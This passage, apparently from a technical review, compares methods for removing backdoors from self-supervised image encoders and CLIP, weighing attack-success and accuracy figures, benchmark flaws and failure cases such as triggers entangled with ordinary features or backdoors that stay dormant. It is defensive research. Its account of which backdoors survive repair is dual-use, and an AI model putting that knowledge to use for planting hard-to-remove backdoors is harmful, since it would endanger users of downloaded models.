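| Pattern used for unlearning | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
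| No repair | 83.20% | 98.99% |
| Arbitrary pattern 1 | 83.77% | 41.44% |
| Arbitrary pattern 2 | 83.75% | 51.25% |
| Arbitrary pattern 3 | 84.27% | 77.44% |
| Recovered trigger | 84.08% | 1.89% |

The arbitrary patterns weakened the attack, but much of that may come from further training on clean images, since $L_2$ alone reduced attack success to 65.27% on the SimCLR encoder. Only the recovered trigger removed the backdoor. Clean accuracy was almost the same with all four patterns, so a defender couldn't use it to tell whether the reconstruction had succeeded.

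A trigger from DECREE did better than the arbitrary patterns but left an attack success rate of 35.23% on an STL10 encoder, compared with 1.86% for SSLDefender's own trigger. However, the comparison takes its figures before repair from an encoder trained with SimCLR and SSLDefender's figures from one trained with BYOL, so the printed accuracy gain of 6.46 points is an error. On the SimCLR encoder, accuracy rose by only 0.35 points, but attack success fell to 1.95%, so the conclusion about the backdoor still holds.

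Zhang and colleagues credit the mutual-information term for the difference and describe DECREE as their search without that term. But DECREE also looks for the smallest pattern that works, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it recovers less than half of the trigger's area. SSLDefender doesn't penalise size, so the difference may instead come from its pattern covering more of the attacker's square. Running SSLDefender's generators with $\eta=0$ would isolate the effect of the mutual-information term.

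Even so, DECREE's trigger was more useful here than in Han and colleagues' mutual-information paper, where unlearning with it mostly failed against BadEncoder. The encoders and training losses differ, so the trigger can't be the only reason for either result.

SSLDefender also worked against triggers that cover the whole image, which Mudjacking failed to reconstruct. On CIFAR10, attack success fell from 89.79% to 0.62% for a faint frequency pattern like CTRL's, and from 92.17% to 1.04% for random noise. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method needs only a pattern that exploits the same backdoor, not an exact copy of the trigger. This fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that a backdoored network responds to a range of triggers.

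### Clean images from the test set

SSLDefender's clean images come from the test set, which is normally reserved for measuring accuracy on unseen images. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these images when they measured accuracy. Qiao and colleagues also repaired their classifiers with test images, but they used 8,000 of the 10,000 in CIFAR10 and kept the other 2,000 for evaluation.

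The repair used 500 images, 5% of the CIFAR10 test set. If the evaluation included them too, the overlap could account for nearly all of the reported 0.88-point gain in accuracy. A classifier that was 83.20% accurate on those images before the repair and got every one right afterwards would gain 0.84 points overall. The effect of overlap is probably much smaller, because the repair uses no labels. Overlap can't explain the low attack success rates. Even if the attack failed on all 500 repair images, an overall rate of 1.89% would mean only 1.99% on the rest. With a clean set of just 1% of the test images, SSLDefender still reduced BadEncoder's success rate to 0.8%.

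The choice of test set could matter more when the encoder and the downstream task use different data. For a CIFAR10 encoder tested on house numbers, Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the clean images were CIFAR10 photographs or house numbers. If they were house numbers, the repair adapted the encoder to the task later used to measure its accuracy, which a defender who doesn't know the downstream task couldn't do. This question matters most for CLIP, because its training collection is private and the defender's clean images must have come from somewhere else.

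## How much backdoor and how much accuracy does each method leave?

Five repair papers use the same test, which is the closest thing the field has to a common benchmark. Each attacks a CIFAR10 encoder with BadEncoder, repairs it, and measures the result with a classifier for STL10. The more successful methods reduce attack success from over 99% to between 2% and 12%, while accuracy falls by between almost nothing and nine percentage points.

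The first eight rows of the table come from this test. SSL-Backdoor has no shared test, so the remaining rows mix encoders and tasks. The table gives all rates as percentages, before and after the repair.

| Attack and task | Repair | Paper | Clean images | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL10 | Fine-tuning | Mutual information | 2,000 | 99.73 → 17.71 | 75.98 → 65.74 |
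| BadEncoder, STL10 | Fine-tuning | Distillation | 2,500 | 99.73 → 22.51 | 76.18 → 68.86 |
| BadEncoder, STL10 | Fine-tuning | SSLDefender | 5% of a test set | 99.97 → 10.67 | 77.58 → 61.78 |
| BadEncoder, STL10 | Distillation, warmed-up student | Distillation | 2,500 | 99.73 → 12.23 | 76.18 → 67.16 |
| BadEncoder, STL10 | MIMIC | Mutual information | 2,000 | 99.73 → 8.86 | 75.98 → 72.22 |
| BadEncoder, STL10 | Unlearning, DECREE's trigger | Mutual information | 2,000 | 99.73 → 88.96 | 75.98 → 69.32 |
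| BadEncoder, STL10 | Mudjacking | Mudjacking | 50,000 | 99.82 → 2.39 | about 76.5, unchanged |
| BadEncoder, STL10 | SSLDefender | SSLDefender | 5% of a test set | 99.97 → 3.06 | 77.58 → 77.54 |
| SSL-Backdoor, STL10 | Fine-tuning | Mutual information | 2,000 | 36.84 → 19.48 | 73.48 → 71.52 |
| SSL-Backdoor, STL10 | MIMIC | Mutual information | 2,000 | 36.84 → 10.35 | 73.48 → 75.12 |
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR10 | SSL-Cleanse | SSL-Cleanse | 5% to 10% of training set | 42.19 → 0.58 | 84.88 → 83.53 |
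| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR10 | SSLDefender | SSLDefender | 5% of a test set | 27.93 → 4.36 | 77.04 → 76.44 |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | Distillation with CompRess | SSL-Backdoor | 32,500 | 34 → 0.8 | 50.1 → 44.6 |

TSC, the fifth paper's method, brought attack success on the shared test down to 4.44% and accuracy from 76.74% to 71.11%.

SSLDefender and Mudjacking look best in the table, but the results aren't directly comparable. The clean sets range from a few hundred images to 50,000, and Mudjacking also needs someone to report a triggered image. More seriously, the three fine-tuning results on the shared test should be similar but aren't, and the attack success rates don't all measure the same thing.

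### Fine-tuning costs 8 points in one paper and 33 in another

In the mutual-information paper, Han and colleagues found that fine-tuning after BadEncoder lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SSLDefender, report a 33-point drop, from 83.20% to 50.17%, for a CIFAR10 encoder. The first figure is an average over six combinations in which the classifier's task differs from the encoder's training data, while the second comes from a test that used CIFAR10 for both. Zhang and colleagues also tested the three tasks that Han and colleagues used, which allows a closer comparison.

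| Downstream task | Fine-tuning, mutual-information paper | Fine-tuning, distillation study | Fine-tuning, SSLDefender paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 83.37 → 77.04 | 82.27 → 78.25 | 82.00 → 44.78 |
| SVHN | 68.71 → 55.12 | 69.32 → 56.99 | 71.22 → 49.25 |
| STL10 | 75.98 → 65.74 | 76.18 → 68.86 | 77.58 → 61.78 |
| Average loss | 10.1 points | 7.9 points | 25.0 points |

The encoders start out almost equally accurate, but fine-tuning lowers accuracy on traffic signs by 4 to 6 points in two papers and by 37 in the third. The results differ even more for encoders attacked with SSL-Backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 encoder lost 49 points, while Han and colleagues' encoders lost fewer than 3 on average.

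In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning cut the STL10 accuracy of an ImageNet encoder from 95.55% to 47.50% and that of a CLIP encoder from 96.56% to 48.12%. Both ended well below the fine-tuned CIFAR10 encoder's 61.78%, even though that encoder had learned from far fewer images. Fine-tuning seems to have overwritten most of what the larger encoders had learned, but it doesn't have to. In the TSC experiments, mode connectivity repair, which starts with light fine-tuning, left an ImageNet encoder at 90.20% on the same task.

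The small clean set may explain some of the lost accuracy. It has 500 images (5% of the CIFAR10 test set), a quarter or a fifth of what Han and colleagues used. But it can't be the whole explanation, because SSLDefender used the same amount of clean data and lost almost no accuracy on STL10.

The training settings are a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues run their own method for 500 passes over 500 images, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256, which makes only about 1,000 small updates to the weights. They run the competing methods with the default settings from the original papers. Those methods were designed for classifiers, where labels help keep the features useful during training, and settings that suit a classifier may be too aggressive for an encoder. Neither of Han and colleagues' papers gives a learning rate or a number of passes for fine-tuning, but both link to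 public code that could settle the matter.

The training objective also differs. Han and colleagues' main experiments use SimCLR encoders, while Zhang and colleagues adapted the competing methods to BYOL. BYOL trains an encoder through two additional small networks, which people usually discard before publishing the encoder. A defender who restarts them from random weights could damage the encoder while they are still learning. None of the papers explains how it handled this.

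Some evidence suggests that the pre-training objective affects how well backdoors can be removed. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* reports that fine-tuning models like CLIP on clean image-text pairs stopped being effective when the models had been pre-trained with a different objective. But BYOL encoders don't seem especially fragile, since Han and colleagues repaired one by distillation and lost only about two points of accuracy.

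The last possibility is that the two papers evaluated their encoders differently. Han and colleagues train a classifier on each encoder for 500 passes. Zhang and colleagues don't describe their classifiers. If they reused a classifier trained before the repair, any method that moved the features would score badly, even if the new features were just as informative. SSLDefender would score well, because it keeps the features close to those of a teacher that began as the same encoder. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, but so would too high a learning rate. Training a new classifier on one of their fine-tuned encoders would show which explanation is right.

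Whatever the cause, a weak baseline exaggerates SSLDefender's advantage. On traffic signs, SSLDefender's accuracy of 79.58% is 35 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning result but only 1.3 points higher than the distillation study's. On STL10, its lead is 16 points over the first result and 9 over the second. The encoders differ, so these comparisons are rough, but SSLDefender is more accurate in both.

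Zhang and colleagues' results for their own method look more consistent. The standard deviations in their paper are unreliable, but they repaired five BYOL encoders that differed in batch size, with similar results. Accuracy changed by between −0.78 and +0.88 points, and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.68% and 1.89%. The example they feature most, which went from 83.20% to 84.08% accuracy, had both the largest gain in accuracy and the highest remaining attack success rate of the five.

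### Why 9% may be a better result than 3%

On the shared test the target class is "truck", and a tenth of the test images are trucks. Some papers count those images in the attack success rate and others leave them out. A rate of 8% to 12% can therefore mean that the backdoor is gone, if trucks are counted, or that it still works on several per cent of the other images, if trucks are left out.

The two kinds of rate can be put on roughly the same scale. Let $R$ be the share of triggered trucks that the classifier still calls trucks. Then

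$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = 0.1\,R + 0.9\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{others}}$$

None of these papers reports $R$. A reasonable guess is that the classifier classifies triggered trucks correctly about as often as ordinary images. For the distilled encoder, $R$ would then be 0.67, and trucks would contribute 6.7 points of the reported 12.23%. The other 5.5 points would come from the remaining nine tenths of the images, a rate of about 6.1%.

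The next table applies this to the other results. The clean encoder's rate comes from the original BadEncoder experiments.

| Encoder | Reported rate | Are trucks counted? | Estimated rate without trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never attacked | 10.38% | Yes | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned, distillation study | 22.51% | Yes | 17.4% |
| Distilled, warmed-up student | 12.23% | Yes | 6.1% |
| MIMIC | 8.86% | Unclear | 1.8% if they are, 8.9% if not |
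| TSC | 4.44% | Apparently not | 4.4% |
| SSLDefender | 3.06% | Apparently not | 3.1% |
| Mudjacking | 2.39% | No | 2.4% |

How well MIMIC did depends on whether its rate counts images of trucks, the target class. If it does, MIMIC removed the backdoor completely and did better than SSLDefender, despite a reported rate almost three times as high. If it doesn't, the trigger still diverts nearly 6% more images than it would with a clean encoder. Han and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to the target, which suggests that they count every image, but their unusually low rates on house numbers suggest that they leave out images already in the target class.

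These estimates are accurate only to within a few percentage points. If triggered trucks were easier to recognise than the average image, with $R=0.9$, the distilled encoder's estimate would fall from 6.1% to 3.6% and the clean encoder's from 3.1% to 1.5%. Differences of a point or two between SSLDefender, Mudjacking and the clean encoder are therefore not meaningful. The fine-tuned encoder clearly keeps some of its backdoor under either assumption.

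A clean encoder's rate under the same conditions would remove most of this guesswork, but Han and colleagues' two papers and Zhang and colleagues' paper don't report one. The omission matters most on unbalanced tasks such as house numbers. SSLDefender's 5.97% there isn't necessarily better than the distilled student's 28.53%, because the lower figure probably leaves out the most common digit.

### House numbers are a poor guide to the features

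A repaired encoder is useful if its features still contain the distinctions that future users will need. Researchers cannot measure this directly, so they train classifiers for a few tasks and report their accuracy. Most of these papers use CIFAR10, STL10, and datasets of traffic signs and house numbers, which have small images and 10 to 43 classes.

Results for classifying house numbers are often the opposite of those for the other tasks. The next table shows accuracies for CIFAR10 encoders. The last four rows are for encoders attacked with BadEncoder. The ANP student started from random weights and learned from a teacher repaired with adversarial neuron pruning.

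| Encoder | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (STL10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never attacked | 82.42% | 57.01% | 75.31% |
| Backdoored, no repair | 83.37% | 68.71% | 75.98% |
| MIMIC | 81.33% | 75.32% | 72.22% |
| SSLDefender | 79.58% | 64.96% | 77.54% |
| ANP student | 45.24% | 80.32% | 66.83% |

The ANP student is the best of the five on house numbers and by far the worst on traffic signs. A defender who tested only house numbers would choose it and end up with an encoder that misreads more than half of all traffic signs. The same combination of student and teacher performed similarly after SSL-Backdoor, with 78.24% on house numbers and 55.23% on traffic signs, so the result probably isn't due to chance or a misprint.

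MIMIC's rise from 68.71% to 75.32% is therefore weak evidence about whether it improved the features, and its accuracy fell on the other two tasks. Because the attack had raised accuracy on house numbers, a repair that perfectly restored the original features would lower that accuracy to about 57%, which would count as severe damage by the usual measurements.

The position of the digits may explain this, though no one has tested the idea. Han and colleagues point out in the distillation study that many of these pictures show several digits, and the label refers to the one in the middle. Contrastive training on random crops teaches an encoder to largely ignore where things are, which makes the middle digit hard to single out. MIMIC and the ANP student both start from random weights and learn to match maps of where the teacher responds, so they may retain more information about position.

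In the distillation study, the ANP student was on average 11.8 points less accurate than the unrepaired encoder across the three tasks. This figure hides a larger average loss of 23.2 points on the two tasks other than house numbers.

The amount of labelled data is also unrealistically large. People use a pretrained encoder because they have few labels, but the house-number classifiers learn from 73,257 labelled images, more than the 50,000 unlabelled images used to train the encoder, and the traffic-sign classifiers learn from 39,200. With so many examples, a classifier can make up for features that have become worse. STL10, with 5,000 labelled images, is closer to normal use.

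Repeating the tests with ten or twenty labels per class would show accuracy losses that a large training set hides. A nearest-neighbour test, which gives each image the class of the most similar labelled images, would be more sensitive still, because it has no trained classifier to compensate for poor features. Tests on images very different from the clean set, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, would show what else the encoder had lost. CLIP's losses after TSC suggest that these further losses could be large.

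### How long a repair takes

Zhang and colleagues timed 100 passes of each approach on CIFAR10, using one consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning took 57 seconds, SSLDefender took 174 and retraining from scratch took 1,601, about 9 times as long as SSLDefender and 28 times as long as fine-tuning. SSLDefender's time includes 63 seconds to search for the trigger, over 50 passes, and 112 seconds of unlearning.

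In practice, researchers run these methods for more than 100 passes. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments use 500 passes of unlearning, at which the whole repair would take about 10 minutes. Han and colleagues train their encoders for 300 passes in the distillation study. At the training speed that Zhang and colleagues measured, that would take about 80 minutes, and the 1,000 passes in the original BadEncoder experiments would take about four and a half hours. Retraining would then take about 8 or 26 times as long as the repair.

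At this scale the time saved hardly matters, because anyone with 50,000 clean images could retrain the encoder overnight. The timing comparison is with retraining on a full dataset, which the defender doesn't have.

For large encoders, the saving should be much greater. The cost of a repair depends on the size of the clean set, whereas the cost of retraining depends on the size of the original collection:

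$$\frac{\text{cost of repair}}{\text{cost of retraining}}\approx c\cdot\frac{N_{\text{clean}}\times \text{repair passes}}{N_{\text{original}}\times \text{training passes}}$$

Here $c$ is the work per image relative to fine-tuning. It is about 2 for SSLDefender's unlearning, judging by its running time. Repairing CLIP with 50,000 images and 500 passes would take 25 million image views, which is as much work as 50 million fine-tuning views if $c=2$. A single pass over CLIP's 400 million training pairs would take at least eight times as much work, and training takes many passes.

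This calculation doesn't show whether such a repair would work. SSLDefender lowered CLIP's accuracy even on easy tasks, and a defender might need far more clean images to avoid that loss.

Searching for a trigger may also take longer on encoders that recognise many kinds of things. SSL-Cleanse runs a separate search for each cluster of images, which took Zheng and colleagues about 20 minutes on ImageNet-100. If the time grows in proportion to the number of clusters, 10,000 clusters instead of 100 would take about 33 hours. That is still much less computation than retraining CLIP, but too slow for a quick check before using a downloaded encoder.

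Repairing an encoder can take almost as much graphics memory as retraining it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, SSLDefender used 3.2 gigabytes, retraining used 3.3 and fine-tuning used 1.5. Someone who has enough memory to run a large encoder but not to train it may therefore be unable to repair it with SSLDefender, even if the repair requires few images.

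## When do these repairs fail?

Most of the repairs described so far were tested against a small patch trigger, on a small network, using trusted clean images from the encoder's own training data. Results usually get worse when researchers change these conditions. A backdoor whose trigger resembles ordinary image features can survive distillation almost intact. Repairing an encoder with clean images from a different dataset removes less of the backdoor and reduces accuracy more. Researchers have run few tests on large encoders. A repaired encoder may still contain a backdoor even if the attack success rate is low.

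### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

In their distillation study, Han and colleagues also tested three attacks that they consider stronger and harder to notice than BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor. These were CTRL, the faint-ripple attack; DRUPE, which keeps the features of triggered images statistically close to those of clean ones; and BLTO, which adapts its trigger to the way contrastive training arranges features.

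| Attack | Attack success, no repair | Attack success, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 44.05% | 9.68% |
| DRUPE | 76.68% | 11.37% |
| BLTO | 52.45% | 40.95% |

Distillation reduced the attack success of CTRL and DRUPE by more than three quarters, but reduced BLTO's by only about a fifth. Initial attack strength doesn't explain the difference, because DRUPE started well above BLTO and ended far below it.

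Han and colleagues' explanation is that BLTO entangles the trigger with the ordinary content of images. In the two-feature encoder from earlier sections, the trigger had its own feature $t$ with its own weight, so a repair could shrink that weight and leave the ordinary feature $s$ alone. Suppose instead that the encoder is $f=s$ and the trigger is a pattern that raises $s$. Then there is no separate weight to shrink, and any student that imitates the teacher well on clean images also copies its response to the trigger, even if the student starts from random weights.

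Han and colleagues don't test this explanation directly. If it is right, a clean encoder would respond to $s$ too, so some of the remaining 40.95% might also occur without a compromised encoder. Stamping BLTO's trigger on the test images and classifying them with a clean encoder would show how much of the 40.95% comes from the attack.

DRUPE can also be harder to remove than it appears from the table. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran Han and colleagues' distillation code on encoders attacked with DRUPE. For a CIFAR10 encoder, the attack success rate fell to 5.36% on STL10 and 0.17% on traffic signs, but only to 57.69% on house numbers. The same procedure left BadEncoder with a success rate of 10.38% on house numbers. The defender had more than 14,000 clean images for this task, so a shortage of clean data probably isn't the reason DRUPE survived.

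That test also gives an independent check on how much distillation reduces accuracy. Distillation after a BadEncoder attack lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 points over six combinations of encoder and task, compared with about 7 points over three tasks in Han and colleagues' recommended setting.

### Larger triggers

Han and colleagues varied the width of BadEncoder's square trigger from 3 to 15 pixels. On traffic signs, distillation worked at every size. On STL10, they report that distillation removed the backdoor completely for squares up to 10 by 10 pixels, but a 15-by-15 square, which covers 22% of a 32-by-32 image, still had an attack success rate of 36.27%.

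They conclude that the larger trigger creates a backdoor too strong to remove. That may be true, but a square covering more than a fifth of the picture can also hide the object in it. A clean classifier might then assign many of these pictures to the same class. The clean encoder's rate of about 10% on STL10 was measured with the 10-by-10 square, so it isn't a safe baseline for the larger one.

In the mutual-information paper, Han and colleagues' other method, MIMIC, reduced attack success for square triggers of 3, 5 and 10 pixels. They didn't test 15 pixels, the size at which distillation had trouble. SSLDefender succeeded against patterns that cover the whole image, so size alone doesn't make a trigger impossible to remove.

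### Are deeper networks easier to repair?

The distillation study suggests that backdoors are easier to remove from deeper encoders, since ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 kept less of the backdoor than ResNet-18. Han and colleagues attribute this to the extra layers at which the student can imitate the teacher.

Three networks from one family are weak evidence for this trend, especially with only one attack, one downstream task and one result per network. The trend also depends entirely on ResNet-18's 24.37%, which probably comes from a student that started from the backdoored weights. With a warmed-up student, the same study reduced ResNet-18's rate to 12.23%, close to ResNet-50's 12.27%, so the choice of student made about as much difference as the choice of network.

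Zhang and colleagues tested their defense, SSLDefender, on four architectures. For the BadEncoder attack, the success rate remaining after repair averaged 1.6% for ResNet-18, 1.2% for ResNet-34, 1.4% for MobileNet-V2 and 4.4% for ShuffleNet-V2 across three datasets. The last two networks are designed for phones and other small devices. ShuffleNet has more layers than ResNet-18 but far fewer weights, and it had the highest remaining attack success in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. This counts against a simple rule about depth, although Han and colleagues' explanation wouldn't apply to SSLDefender, because it matches only final features. The chart with these results also repeats the same accuracies for all four attacks, so its numbers need checking.

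How much of the backdoor survived distillation depended little on whether the encoder was pretrained with SimCLR, MoCo v2 or BYOL. But all three methods learn by comparing altered copies of the same image, so their similar results are weak evidence about encoders trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image.

### When the clean set isn't clean, or comes from elsewhere

A defender who collects images from the web may also collect some of the attacker's poisoned images. Han and colleagues tested this with MIMIC and report that it still reduced attack success when 25% of its clean set was poisoned.

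This is surprising, because MIMIC's teacher is the unrepaired encoder. Suppose a quarter of the images contain the full trigger ($t=1$) and the student matches the teacher's output in the two-feature example. The gradient for the student's trigger weight $b$ is then

$$0.25\cdot 2(b-5)=0.5\,(b-5)$$

This is 25 times as large as when every image had only a trace of the trigger, $t=0.1$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the student's trigger weight moves halfway to the teacher's in about 139 steps. MIMIC's attention and contrastive losses would have to counteract this movement.

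Han and colleagues don't describe the poisoned images or say whether the images carried the encoder's own trigger. If the trigger was different, the test shows only that MIMIC tolerates some unusual images. There is reason for caution because, in Ma's work, a student trained on poisoned distillation data acquired a backdoor even though its teacher was clean.

A more common problem is that the defender has trusted images, but not from the encoder's training dataset. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) say in *DEFUSE* that clean images from that dataset are usually unavailable in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by replacing some of SSLDefender's clean CIFAR10 images with images from another dataset. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

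| Clean images used | BadEncoder | SSL-Backdoor | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 83.20 / 98.99 | 89.40 / 30.93 | 89.40 / 32.45 | 89.80 / 31.91 |
| CIFAR10 only | 84.08 / 1.89 | 87.42 / 2.09 | 88.73 / 0.79 | 87.50 / 0.96 |
| Part STL10 | 80.59 / 8.21 | 79.58 / 15.24 | 81.77 / 10.45 | 80.02 / 7.76 |
| Part traffic signs | 73.47 / 6.60 | 72.39 / 18.48 | 76.20 / 16.62 | 76.93 / 10.03 |
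| Part house numbers | 75.17 / 6.22 | 80.13 / 11.82 | 81.06 / 9.40 | 80.53 / 10.29 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the result for BadEncoder with STL10, where attack success fell to 8.21% and accuracy fell by about three points. The other results are less encouraging. With traffic signs, the repair cut SSL-Backdoor's attack success by less than half, to 18.48%, and lowered accuracy by 17 points. Most of that 18.48% probably comes from the backdoor, because a clean classifier with 72% accuracy and evenly spread errors would have an attack success rate of only about 3%.

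The defender in these cases still had some images from the original collection, CIFAR10, though Zhang and colleagues don't say how many they replaced. A defender with none of the original images could get worse results.

The source of the images also affected distillation in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' tests, and images from the downstream task weren't necessarily better for removing the backdoor. They repaired a CIFAR10 encoder attacked with BadEncoder, using either CIFAR10 images or an equal number from the downstream task. For STL10, using the task's own images lowered accuracy from 64.41% to 54.49%. For house numbers, it raised accuracy from 66.68% to 71.75%, but it also raised the remaining attack success from 10.38% to 32.32%.

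### Larger encoders and vision transformers

Most of the evidence comes from ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. People who download an encoder usually want a much larger one, trained on a wider range of images.

The few tests on larger image collections suggest that removing the backdoor is often possible but lowers accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues distilled ImageNet encoders on about 2,000 images from ten ImageNet classes. Attack success fell from 36.48% to 3.12% for SSL-Backdoor and from 58.46% to 4.67% for CorruptEncoder. Accuracy on the ten classes fell from about 82% to 70% in both cases.

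SSLDefender lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of six points, and TSC made CLIP lose abilities that the clean images used for the repair didn't exercise. On traffic signs, TSC reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 99.40% to 5.32%, while mode connectivity repair left it at 99.21%. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* omits SSL-Cleanse from this comparison because that method's unlearning procedure is built around SimCLR. A repair designed for one kind of pretraining may need to be redesigned for another.

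Abdelraheem and colleagues did better on CLIP when they used the true trigger. Their method also worked on large image-captioning tasks. However, a defender who has only a suspicious downloaded model doesn't have the trigger.

There is even less evidence on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. The version of CLIP that Jia and colleagues attacked and SSLDefender later repaired is a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues list vision transformers as future work and suggest that the exchange between patches might create its own vulnerabilities.

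*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a vision transformer, the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP's image encoder. It adds a classifier to the encoder and trains both for ten passes over CIFAR10, with 10% of the images poisoned. It then applies its unlearning method, BI-BAU, to the trained model. One version left an average of 5.08% on Q-ASR, the paper's measure of attack success, and lowered accuracy by 5.70 points. Another left 10.27% and lowered accuracy by 8.06 points.

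This is encouraging for transformers, but repairing a backdoored encoder is a different problem, because here the public CLIP weights were clean and the backdoor entered during a short period of training with labels. BadEncoder changes the encoder before any downstream classifier exists, and SSL-Backdoor acts throughout pretraining. A backdoor from either attack could be harder or easier to remove from a transformer.

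None of the repair experiments described so far used an encoder from the DINO family, a widely used group of self-supervised vision transformers. Chen and colleagues use DINOv2, but only as a trusted reference for checking another encoder.

### Building on trusted parts instead

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that defenders should look for a few trustworthy images and neurons instead of searching for the backdoor. A method that removes the bad parts of a network has to assume how they differ from the good parts, and a new attack or a different way of training can make that assumption false. The researchers argue that finding a few clean images and neurons is easier than finding every bad one, because clean ones are more alike than bad ones.

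Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which needs no clean data. CLP calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input, then deletes the channels with unusually high limits. This assumes that a backdoor depends on strong amplification. In an ordinary backdoored classifier, channels with higher limits did tend to react more to the trigger, but in an encoder attacked with DRUPE there was no reliable relationship. None of the deletion thresholds tested, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, combined low attack success with high accuracy.

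Their alternative, Trusted Core (T-Core), is for someone who has a suspect encoder and a labelled dataset for one task. The dataset may be poisoned too, and the user's computer can't train the whole encoder. T-Core works as follows:

1. Select the most credible 1% of the labelled images in each class. A credible image belongs to its class's largest cluster at several layers of the network, and keeps the same neighbours from its class at each layer.
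2. Expand this selection. Train a classifier on the remaining images while also training it on the trusted images with wrong labels. The images that the classifier then fits worst are almost all clean, so add them to the trusted set.
3. Adjust the encoder's normalisation settings to make the classifier perform badly on the whole dataset. Then learn a mask that restores its accuracy on the trusted images by choosing how much of each channel to use.
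4. Keep the roughly 90% of channels that the mask favours and reset the others to random weights. Train the reset channels and a new classifier on the trusted images, gradually adding more images to the trusted set.

If $\hat\theta$ is the encoder's weights after the deliberate damage, $m$ the mask and $h$ the encoder and classifier together, the third step finds the mask that minimises

$$\mathrm{mean}_{(x,y)}\;\ell\big(h(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big)$$

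where $\ell$ is the classification loss and the average covers the trusted images. A channel has to help with ordinary classification to keep its place, whether or not it looks suspicious.

The selection of images worked well, with no poisoned images in the initial 1% in 212 of 225 tests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then compared the encoder repair with Han and colleagues' distillation, using clean labelled data for both. The table averages their individual results over six combinations of encoder and task. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

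| Repair | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 / 98.8 | 69.3 / 91.7 |
| Distillation, pretraining images | 58.9 / 7.2 | 56.7 / 16.1 |
| Distillation, downstream images | 58.5 / 10.1 | 57.9 / 11.4 |
| T-Core, trusted channels only | 61.5 / 1.5 | 63.3 / 3.7 |
| T-Core, other channels retrained | 83.4 / 2.1 | 84.3 / 1.8 |

Most of the accuracy in the last row, which looks far better than any repair covered earlier, comes from training part of the encoder with labels for the task it will perform. On house numbers, a CIFAR10 encoder went from about 65% accuracy to 92%, more than removing a backdoor could achieve by itself. (BadEncoder and DRUPE have identical results for that task, 92.20% and 2.82%, so one pair is probably a copying error.) The row with only the trusted channels is a fairer comparison, and it still beats distillation on both measures, particularly against DRUPE on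 house numbers, where the attack success rate was 5.23% instead of 57.69%. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than before the repair.

These results support the criticism of pruning more than that of repair in general, because fine-tuning and distillation don't try to identify bad neurons. A student that starts from random weights and copies the teacher only on clean images is already built from trusted material. Like pruning, T-Core has to choose which channels to keep, but it uses a better test.

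T-Core also assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in each class and that the channels useful for clean images are mostly free of the backdoor. BLTO could violate the second assumption because its trigger supposedly relies on ordinary features, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues didn't include it among the five encoder attacks they tested. T-Core chooses channels for a single task, so it doesn't produce a repaired encoder that can be reused for any task.

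Even a perfect repair of the encoder can't protect a user whose labelled images contain a backdoor. In the same paper, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used a clean encoder trained on STL10 but poisoned 20% of the target-class images in the labelled CIFAR10 training set. The resulting classifier assigned 92.21% of triggered images to the target class.

### Why a low attack success rate isn't a guarantee

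In nearly all these experiments, the researchers know the trigger and use it to test the repair. If none of 8,000 representative test images with the trigger is classified as the target class, the true success rate for that trigger is below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to other triggers, target classes or downstream tasks.

Testing every trigger is impossible, because even a 10-by-10 square of black or white pixels at one fixed position allows $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A proof that bounded the encoder's response to all triggers of a given size would make testing each one unnecessary, but none of the repairs described here provides one.

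An encoder might keep a backdoor after a repair because it had two triggers and the repair addressed only one, or because it responds to patterns that the attacker never used. The backdoor might also stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the encoder, as in Jin and colleagues' attack.

Tests against adaptive attacks, where the attacker knows about the repair, are more informative than tests against standard attacks, but only if the attack works before the repair. MIMIC reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 33.29% to 11.88%. Since that attack already failed two thirds of the time, the result doesn't show how well MIMIC would work against an adaptive attack with an initial success rate near 100%.

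Running a detector on the repaired encoder can't reliably confirm that the backdoor is gone either. SSL-Cleanse's detector missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders in its own evaluation. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to evaluate detectors that need no clean images. Existing methods failed on most pre-trained models, and the paper warns that they create a false sense of security.

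A defender can instead check each image as it arrives. DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues' method, trains an image generator to redraw a picture from the suspect encoder's features. If the input is an ordinary picture of a dog, the redrawn picture should also show a dog, but if the input contains a trigger, the redrawn picture is more likely to show the attacker's target or something meaningless. DEFUSE then uses DINOv2 to compare the two pictures and flags the input if they differ too much.

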